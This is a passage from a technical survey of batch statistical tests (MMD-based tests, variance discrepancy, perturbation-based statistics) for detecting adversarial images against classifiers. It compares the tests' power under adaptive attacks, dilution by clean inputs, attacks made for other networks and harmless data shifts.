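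They compared the matrices with two kernels, one applied to the matrices directly and one to their logarithms. Suppose there is only one feature, so each matrix is a single number, the feature's variance under noise. Let this variance be 0.01 for a clean image and 0.09 for an adversarial one. With a distance scale of 1, the direct kernel gives exp(−0.08²) ≈ 0.99, so the two images look almost identical. The logarithms differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the second kernel gives exp(−2.2²) ≈ 0.008.

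In an artificial example with a straight class boundary, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that VD responds to how spread out the suspect sample is and PCD to how close it is to the boundary. When they widened the sample without moving it closer to the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved it towards the boundary without widening it, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

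PCD is slower because the network has to process every noisy copy. A USAD test on 50 CIFAR-10 images took 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.016 for VD alone.

### Combining the two statistics

USAD puts the two values in a list T = (VD, PCD) and computes

USAD = Tᵀ Σ⁻¹ T,

where Σ records how much VD and PCD vary, and how strongly they vary together, between pairs of clean samples. This is the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance. The defender estimates Σ once from clean images, keeps it fixed, and sets the threshold with a permutation test.

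The formula gives less weight to evidence that both statistics share. Suppose each statistic equals 2 of its own standard deviations. If the two are uncorrelated, the combined value is 2² + 2² = 8. If their correlation is 0.9, the combined value is only about 4.2, because the second statistic mostly repeats the first.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ε = 4/255, averaged over 1,000 repetitions:

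| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

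VD alone achieves a perfect score, so adding PCD could not improve the result in this experiment. PCD is more useful on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Against FGSM at the same ε with 50 images, VD had a power of 0.516, PCD 0.931 and USAD 0.966.

Weaker attacks are still hard to detect. With ε = 1/255 and 50 CIFAR-10 images, USAD's power ranged from 0.219 against BIM to 0.810 against FGSM, while SAMMD's never exceeded 0.192.

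Reported power varies between seemingly similar experiments. For SAMMD with 50 images and ε = 4/255, one table gives a power of 0.832 against PGD and another gives 0.562. For PCD at ε = 3/255, the figures are 0.924 and 0.313. Variation of this size would not eliminate the gap between VD and SAMMD with 10 images.

### Is MMD insensitive to spread?

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is insensitive to differences in spread because it compares only mean embeddings. When they plotted feature spread and MMD for clean and adversarial batches, the spreads of the two kinds of batch were clearly separate, but their MMD values largely overlapped.

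The plot shows a real weakness in small batches, but the general claim is too strong. With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is above zero whenever the spreads differ. For a Gaussian kernel, it is even possible to say how far above zero. The average similarity within p is ‖μ_p‖², the squared length of its mean embedding, so V(p) = 1 − ‖μ_p‖² and

V(p) − V(q) = ‖μ_q‖² − ‖μ_p‖² = (‖μ_q‖ − ‖μ_p‖) × (‖μ_q‖ + ‖μ_p‖).

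The lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them, which here is the MMD. Neither length exceeds 1, so the second factor is at most 2. It follows that

VD ≤ 4 × MMD²

when both use the same kernel on the same features. MMD therefore registers every difference that VD does. This limit applies to the full distributions, and estimates from small samples can break it, as the four-point example did.

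VD can still need fewer inputs because it estimates a single number. MMD adds up the differences in every direction the kernel can represent, including chance differences in directions the attack did not affect.

If V is 0.5 for clean features and 0.6 for adversarial ones, the squared MMD could be as low as 0.0056. With 10 images in each batch and the centred kernel's typical size set to 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, the estimate of the squared MMD has a standard deviation of about 0.028 when both batches are clean, which is five times that minimum. If an image's average similarity to the others varies by 0.03 from image to image, the estimated difference in V has a standard deviation of about 0.034. The true difference of 0.1 is about three times as large, so VD would usually detect it.

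Two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit this explanation, under which measuring more kinds of difference helps only if the attack causes them. They compared VD with maximum variance discrepancy, an existing statistic that compares the whole pattern of variation in the features, not just the total. VD had more power against all four attacks they tried (0.957 versus 0.522 for FGSM). They also added MMD to USAD as a third statistic, which lowered the power from 0.769 to 0.611 at ε = 1/255.

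Choosing a better bandwidth does not seem to be enough to fix SAMMD's low power. When Zhou and colleagues varied its bandwidth over a 16-fold range at ε = 2/255, SAMMD's power stayed between 0.280 and 0.318, while VD's power was about 0.78 throughout.

### Tests that combine several kernels

Combining kernels helped MMD much more. The three combined tests in the table use different methods to reduce the risk of choosing a bad kernel.

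MMDAgg runs a separate test for each kernel and adjusts the thresholds together to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level.

MMD-FUSE merges the estimates into one number before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives the formula as

FUSE = (1/λ) × log(average over kernels of exp(λ × MMD²)),

where λ is a positive number. The result is a soft maximum, which lies between the average and the largest value. If two kernels give an MMD² of 0.2 and 0, and λ is 50, the result is about 0.19, while the plain average is 0.1. Taking the largest value outright has a drawback, because it can only rise as the tester adds kernels, whether or not they are relevant.

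MMD-DUAL learns several kernels and combines them with the formula that USAD later adopted. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed why correlations between the kernels' results matter. When they paired one kernel with each of two others on artificial data, the pair with the weaker kernel performed better because its results were less correlated. Adding a very different kernel with almost no power of its own did not help. In another experiment, some random sets of 5 kernels performed better than the full set of 20.

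With 20 images, MMD-DUAL reached a power of 0.978, about twice SAMMD's 0.486. Much of SAMMD's weakness in small batches therefore comes from its kernel rather than from MMD itself. With 10 images, VD still did clearly better than MMD-DUAL, with a power of 1.000 against 0.752.

That lead might shrink if the competing tests used more kernels. Zhou and colleagues limited each one to two kernels, to match the two statistics in USAD, although the experiment with sets of 5 and 20 shows that more kernels do not always help. The figures for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE are also less certain than the others because of the possible label swap mentioned earlier.

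VD and PCD also have the practical advantage of needing no training. According to *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021), a learned kernel overfits when it has too few training samples, picking up chance features of those samples. A defender with only 10 suspicious images can hardly set any aside for training.

### Adaptive attacks on USAD

Zhou and colleagues also modified PGD to raise the classifier's total loss while lowering the detector's statistic. They ran a separate attack against each test, again on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255:

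| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

VD had done best against ordinary PGD but lost the most power. Apparently, an attacker can easily restore a normal feature spread. PCD lost less power, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is harder to make an image that is stable under noise and still fools the classifier.

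USAD had more power than the results for its two component tests, VD and PCD, would suggest. If the tests were independent, and each had only the power it showed against the attack aimed at it, at least one would raise the alarm on 1 − (1 − 0.186) × (1 − 0.388) ≈ 50% of batches of 10. USAD raised it on 82%. The combined formula may detect evidence too weak for either test alone, or the attack on USAD may have been poorly optimised.

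The attack may have been weak. The iterative attacks in these experiments took only five steps, each a fifth of the permitted perturbation. Zhou and colleagues also gave the statistic a fixed weight in the loss, whereas Kaya and colleagues varied the weight on concealment and found that it made a large difference. Zhou and colleagues cite that work as an inspiration but report no results for its attack, SIA.

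The limit on VD matters for SIA because an attacker who brings the MMD between two sets of features close to zero also brings VD close to zero, if both use the same kernel. But the limit is loose. In the earlier example, even with a squared MMD of 0.0056, the two sets could differ in spread enough for VD to detect it from 10 images. PCD is not subject to this limit, because images with natural features can still react unnaturally to noise.

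In a second adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty for detection and ran 200 steps per image. They attacked PCD and USAD, and also PFD, a detector that judges one image at a time.

*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) introduces PFD, a detector trained on many variations of the noise that FGSM produces, with the aim of also detecting attacks it was not trained on. Against attackers who did not know about the detector, it reached an AUC of 99.3% on MIM, an iterative attack.

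The adaptive attack reduced PFD's detection rate to zero, while PCD detected 41.5% of 50-image batches and USAD detected 44.8%. The perturbations had an average L2 size of only 0.072. PFD's rate is per image and the others are per batch, but combining PFD's results across a batch would not help, because it flagged no images.

USAD was therefore more robust than PFD, but it still missed more than half of the batches. With the same number of images, it had caught every batch from the adaptive PGD attack, so the estimate of its robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Both evaluations come from the team that designed the test.

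### Comparing scores from a diffusion model

Some successors to the pixel test do not use the attacked classifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, applied MMD to the output of a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. Their detector, EPS-AD, tests each input individually, so it doesn't need a batch of suspect images.

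A diffusion model estimates the score of an image, which is the direction to change each pixel to make the image more probable. This score is unrelated to a classifier's class scores. Adversarial images usually have larger scores than natural ones, but at any single noise level the two groups overlap a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise at many levels and average the resulting scores. They call this average, S(x), the expected perturbation score.

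They then compute MMD between n natural images and a "batch" that contains only the test image y:

MMD² = average k(S(x), S(x′)) − 2 × average k(S(x), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y)).

The first term is the same for every test image, and with a Gaussian kernel the last term is always 1, so only the middle term can distinguish one image from another. That term is the average similarity between the test image's score and the scores of natural images. EPS-AD is in effect a kernel density detector like that of Feinman and colleagues, but it uses diffusion scores instead of the classifier's features. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a trained deep kernel.

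The EPS-AD paper reports that its method consistently outperformed earlier detectors in tests against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also proves that an attack shifts the expected perturbation score if natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction.

The proof does not explain why scores should work better than pixels. Under its assumption, the score at each noise level is the noisy image's pixel-by-pixel difference from the mean, divided by a constant, so comparing scores would be the same as comparing noisy pixels on another scale.

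Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, which suggests a better explanation. For a Gaussian distribution, the score divides each deviation from the mean by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 0.1 changes the score by 0.4 where the standard deviation is 0.5, but by 40 where it is 0.05. Scores would therefore magnify changes that are rare in natural images, much as the Mahalanobis distance does for features.

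EPS-AD is not tied to a particular classifier, so a defender can use the same detector to protect several classifiers. It does rely on a diffusion model, and Zhou and colleagues point out that EPS-AD is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion models.

### Cleaning a batch instead of rejecting it

*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), also known as *One Stone, Two Birds*, still uses large batches but makes an alarm less disruptive. It combines an MMD test with a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the adversarial perturbation. Like SAMMD, the test compares both the attacked classifier's features and the pixels.

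The defence works as follows:

1. The defender tunes the kernel on clean and adversarial images.
2. The defender trains the denoiser on adversarial images with added random noise. Its loss is the MMD between its output and clean images, plus a small penalty for wrong classifications.
3. In use, the defender compares each incoming batch with a set of clean images. If the MMD is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise it goes through the denoiser first.

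Zhang and colleagues choose the threshold from validation data instead of using a permutation test, so they have no guaranteed limit on false alarms. But a false alarm does less harm in their system than in one that discards suspicious batches, because the classifier still labels the images.

They evaluated the defence against an adaptive attack on the whole system. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a defended WideResNet classifier labelled 94.2% of clean images and 67.5% of attacked images correctly. The best alternative on attacked images, a network trained on adversarial examples, labelled 87.5% of clean images and 63.4% of attacked images correctly. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the new defence labelled 53.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42.2% for the best alternative.

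Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an attacker should struggle to evade the test. They prove that

error on adversarial images ≤ error on clean images + L1 divergence,

where the L1 divergence is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of images. An attacker who makes the distributions more alike must therefore cause fewer errors.

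The theorem is about L1 divergence, however, and a test that measures MMD can miss an attack even when the L1 divergence is large. SIA's images fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier 97% of the time, so if the classifier was rarely wrong on clean images, the L1 divergence must have been at least about 0.9. MMD tests with 100 of those images still had no useful power.

The defence does not solve the small-batch problem either. Zhang and colleagues tried batches of 10 to 110 images and found that accuracy on clean images became stable only at about 100, so they used batches of 100 throughout. They suggest holding users' inputs in a queue until there are enough to test, and they leave it to future work to find statistics that need fewer inputs.

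## Do the tests hold up with mixed batches, unfamiliar target models and harmless changes in the data?

The tests hold up only partly. In most of the experiments so far, every suspect input was adversarial and targeted the network whose features the test used, and all the clean inputs came from one source. None of these conditions is guaranteed in deployment. SAMMD loses nearly all its power when most of a batch is clean, and often loses much of it when the attack targets a different network. USAD does better in both cases, but it also misses attacks that make up a small share of the batch, and any two-sample test can flag a harmless change in the data.

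### How clean queries dilute an attack

Kaya and colleagues point out that earlier batch detectors assume a batch is either all adversarial or all natural, which makes them less practical. Zhou and colleagues dropped that assumption and mixed clean images into batches of 50. They used CIFAR-10 and PGD with ε = 4/255. The table shows how often each test raised the alarm:

| Share of adversarial images | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
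|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.908 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

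When 20% of the images were adversarial, SAMMD raised the alarm barely more often than on clean batches. (MMD-FUSE's 0.908 on unmixed batches is 1.000 in another of the paper's tables, because of the possible label swap with MMDAgg, but neither test exceeds 0.1 at a 20% share.)

Clean images in a mixed batch make an attack harder to detect because they bring the batch's mean embedding closer to the clean one. If a share a of the batch is adversarial, the batch's mean embedding is (1 − a) times the clean one plus a times the adversarial one. Its distance from the clean embedding is therefore a times the distance for a fully adversarial batch, and the squared MMD is a² times its full value. At a = 0.2, the squared MMD is 4% of its full value. Chance variation in the estimate does not shrink with it, so the defender would need about 25 times as many images in each sample, or 1,250 instead of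 50.

An attacker can easily weaken the test by sending clean queries along with the adversarial ones. If the test compares two samples of n inputs each, and k inputs in one sample are adversarial, the ratio of squared MMD to chance variation is proportional to n × (k/n)² = k²/n, which falls as clean queries are added. Ten adversarial images alone give a ratio of 10, in arbitrary units, but adding 40 clean images reduces it to 2. SAMMD detected 29.2% of batches made up of ten adversarial images, but only 5.2% when 40 clean images were added.

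Variance discrepancy (VD), which compares how widely features spread, is diluted too. The spread of a mixed batch differs from the clean spread by

a × [V(adversarial) − V(clean) + (1 − a) × MMD²].

The last term appears because mixing two separate groups widens the spread. Squaring the whole expression gives the factor a² again, so VD has no special protection against dilution, but it starts with a much stronger signal.

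The formula also implies that VD alone would miss some attacks. Suppose V is 0.5 for clean features and 0.48 for adversarial ones, and the squared MMD between them is 0.025. At a = 0.2, the bracket is −0.02 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0, so VD alone could not detect the attack, however many images it tested. Nobody has shown that an attacker can arrange this in practice.

USAD did worse than VD on the most diluted batches, probably because PCD, the statistic it combines with VD, had almost no signal left and mainly added noise. But USAD did much better than VD against adaptive attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested dilution and adaptation separately, but an attacker could combine them.

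Diluting a sample with benign inputs also weakens the test on data other than images. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest Invehicle Network Intrusion* (Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues, 2022) applied the MMD test to messages on a car's internal network, which a classifier checks for intrusions. The test became less reliable once slightly more than 10% of the sample was benign for one attack, and at about 40% for FGSM with ε = 0.5.

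The test also missed some undiluted attacks that greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. FGSM with ε = 0.29 cut it from about 97.5% to 18%, and the decision-tree attack cut it to 34%, but the test detected neither in samples that mixed all the traffic classes.

### Rare attacks

Zhou and colleagues also tried smaller shares and larger batches, with a stronger attack (PGD with ε = 8/255) and a fixed reference set of 100 clean images. These are the results for USAD:

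| Share of adversarial images | 50 images | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

At a 10% share, MMD-DUAL reached a power of 0.578 with 1,000 images. The power of SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE stayed close to their false-alarm rates at every batch size.

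USAD's power levels off partly because the reference set stays small. Zhou and colleagues give an informal rule in which power depends on a² × N, where N = nm / (n + m) is the effective sample size for n reference images and m suspect images. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 suspect images only raises N from 33 to 91, and N stays below 100 for any batch size.

A larger reference set should help a lot, and clean images are usually easy to collect in advance. At a 10% share and 1,000 suspect images, a² × N is 0.91, and USAD detected 96% of batches. If the reference set also had 1,000 images, a 5% share would give 1.25, so USAD should do at least as well. By the same rule, a 1% share would need about 18,000 images in each sample. The 5% and 1% figures are extrapolations, as Zhou and colleagues did not test such large reference sets.

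Rare attacks are difficult for single-input detectors too. If 10 of 1,000 queries are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 50 clean ones, so most of its alarms are false.

A batch monitor has a similar problem over time because false alarms accumulate. A service that receives a million queries a day and tests them in windows of 50 runs 20,000 tests a day. At the 0.05 level, it can expect about 1,000 false alarms a day even if nobody attacks. Lowering the level to 0.001 would cut this to about 20, but it would also reduce the test's power somewhat. Each test would then need at least 999 shuffles, while Zhou and colleagues used 100.

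The 5% limit is also an average over possible reference sets. If a defender happens to draw an unusual set and compares every window with it, false alarms may be more frequent until the set is replaced.

### Attacks made for another network

Gao and colleagues found that SAMMD still works when the attack targets one network and the features come from another. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as the two networks, with PGD at ε = 8/255 and batches of 10 to 100 images, and they show the results only in graphs. They attribute the result to adversarial images made for one network often affecting another.

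Zhou and colleagues got much worse results for SAMMD, using features from ResNet-18, batches of 50 images and ε = 4/255. Against AutoAttack, SAMMD's power was 0.995 when the attack targeted ResNet-18 itself, but 0.387 when it targeted WideResNet-28 and 0.365 when it targeted a Swin Transformer, which has a very different design.

Batch size does not explain the disagreement, since 50 is within the range that Gao and colleagues tried. Perturbation size may explain part of it. Even when the attack and the features use the same ResNet-18, SAMMD's power against PGD with 50 images rises from 0.832 at ε = 4/255 to 0.986 at 8/255. The choice of networks probably matters too, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are two sizes of the same design. Neither study varied the two factors separately.

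The drop from 0.995 to 0.387 also combines two changes, because the attack on WideResNet-28 produces different images. Zhou and colleagues ran the tests on WideResNet-28's own features as well, which makes it possible to separate the changes roughly. The table shows power against attacks on WideResNet-28:

| Attack | SAMMD, own features | SAMMD, ResNet-18 features | VD, own features | VD, ResNet-18 features | USAD, own features | USAD, ResNet-18 features |
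|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.748 | 0.387 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.860 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.356 | 0.227 | 0.484 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.497 | 0.769 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.321 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

SAMMD reached only 0.748 against AutoAttack even when it used the attacked network's own features, so the mismatch between networks accounts for a little over half of the drop. The mismatch improved SAMMD's result against FGSM.

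For VD and USAD, the other network's features were at least as good in every row, and for VD against PGD they were far better. The attacked network is therefore not necessarily the best source of features for a defender. Using a different network could also make an adaptive attack harder, since the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) was easier to detect on a network it was not made for.

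PCD also detected every batch made for another network. This is surprising, because PCD is meant to detect images near a class boundary, and there is no particular reason to expect an image made for a Swin Transformer to lie near one of ResNet-18's boundaries. PCD may be responding to some other trace of the perturbation, which an attacker might be able to remove while still causing the misclassification.

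The harm from SAMMD's misses depends on which network the defender is protecting. If the defender is protecting the WideResNet and uses ResNet-18 only to supply features for the monitor, every missed batch is a successful attack. If the defender is protecting ResNet-18 and the attacker used the WideResNet as a substitute, many of the images may not fool ResNet-18, and missing those that don't does little harm. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the transferred images fooled ResNet-18.

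VD's results also vary with the network. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, VD detected FGSM attacks less often when the perturbation was larger, with power falling from 0.811 at ε = 3/255 to 0.643 at 8/255. PCD and USAD detected every batch at both sizes.

### Harmless changes

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose the reference set is half 4s and half 9s, and a clean batch is 80% 4s and 20% 9s. The difference between the mean embeddings of the batch and the reference set is 0.3 times the difference between the mean embeddings of 4s and 9s, so the squared MMD is 0.09 times the squared MMD between the two digits.

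With the similarities from the earlier example of an attack that swaps 4s and 9s, this comes to 0.036 for the pixel kernel and 0.126 for the kernel that multiplies features by pixels. The attack gave 0.2 with the second kernel. So features that separate the classes well also make a harmless shift easier to detect.

Kaya and colleagues deal with label shift by matching the reference set to the batch. If the network classifies 40 of 50 suspect images as 4s, the defender draws 40 reference images that the network also classifies as 4s. This prevents alarms caused only by a change in class proportions, but it discards useful evidence when an attack pushes every image into one class.

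Matching can also make a permutation test reject too rarely. The two original samples have the same number of inputs from each predicted class, but ordinary shuffling breaks this match, which makes the shuffled MMDs larger and raises the threshold. Shuffling only within each predicted class would avoid this. The effect may partly explain why some detection rates against SIA were close to zero instead of 5%.

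Matching does not help when the images themselves change. Kaya and colleagues added artificial snow to Tiny-ImageNet photographs, and an MMD test on penultimate-layer features detected the change every time with 100 images. The snow was not an attack, though a model's owner may well want the alert, since snow can also make a classifier less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues tested a milder change using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. PCD wrongly flagged 7.77% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50 images and VD flagged 9.75%, compared with the intended 5%. Both detected every batch of PGD images with ε = 4/255. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD still detected 99.57% of PGD batches and VD 99.93%.

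This was an easy case because the batches were entirely adversarial, the attack was not adaptive, and the thresholds were set using the same harmless change that the experiment then measured. A real defender would have to anticipate which changes to tolerate. Larger batches would make diluted attacks easier to detect, but they would also raise the false-alarm rates, because a consistent test will, given enough samples, detect any difference it can measure, however harmless.

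Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the test for equality with a test for closeness, which raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a tolerated amount. But an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the difference below that amount. If a full attack has a squared MMD of 0.2 and the defender tolerates 0.002, then by the a² rule any attack that makes up less than 10% of the traffic stays below the limit, however many queries the defender collects.

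Their video experiment illustrates how much the results depend on the reference set. They compared 40-frame clips from clean and attacked videos and detected 81.5% of the attacks, with no false alarms when they compared clean clips with each other. Frames from one video look so alike that clean clips from two different videos should normally differ in distribution and trigger a false alarm. The absence of false alarms therefore suggests that the compared clips came from the same video. A deployed monitor would not have the clean original to compare against.

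### Uses, access and cost

Besides the responses described earlier, a defender who monitors traffic can slow down the source of a flagged window. A batch test can also vet data before anyone uses it. Gao and colleagues describe a company that hires annotators to label training data, some of whom a competitor has bribed to insert adversarial examples. In another scenario, a customer is choosing between AI providers, and a dishonest provider plants adversarial examples in the customer's test data after training its own model on them. The company or customer could test each annotator's contribution separately. These tests suit vetting better than monitoring because the samples can be large, there is less hurry, and the aim is to judge an annotator rather than a single image. But a test may miss an annotator who alters only a few images, because the unaltered images make the altered ones harder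 to detect, and an annotator who works on an unusual set of classes may trigger a false alarm.

No batch test can guarantee that it will correctly identify the adversarial inputs. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into a contribution from each input, which can be used to rank the inputs by how suspicious they are. For example, if the batch is more spread out than the reference set, VD gives the highest ranks to the inputs least similar to the rest of the batch. An unusual clean photograph could also rank high, and the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole.

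Aliyu and colleagues instead propose retraining the classifier with an extra class for the flagged data, as Grosse and colleagues had done with known adversarial examples. In their experiments, they used adversarial samples they had made themselves. Samples from a flagged batch would be less reliable, because any clean inputs among them would be mislabeled. Accuracy also depended on the choice of attacks. It was 97.6% with two attacks in the extra class but 63.3% with four.

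SAMMD and USAD both need a network's internal features. A model's provider has these, but a customer who sees only labels or scores does not, and Zhou and colleagues leave that case to future work. The customer could try using features from a different network, as in the ResNet-18 experiments, but those experiments covered only networks trained on the same kind of data.

The tests run fast enough for most uses. With 50 images in each sample, a SAMMD test took 0.024 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.097 on ImageNet. USAD took 0.772 seconds on ImageNet, fast enough to check about 65 queries a second if the windows do not overlap. Reducing PCD's noisy copies from 200 to 100 left its power on CIFAR-10 unchanged and cut the total time from 0.643 to 0.374 seconds in a test with 100 reference images and 10 suspect ones.

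Tests that tune their kernel are slower. In the study by Gao and colleagues, SAMMD took 12.5 seconds on older hardware, including kernel tuning, compared with 1.2 seconds for the untuned pixel test. A monitor that retuned the kernel on every window to make the test harder to evade would incur that delay each time.
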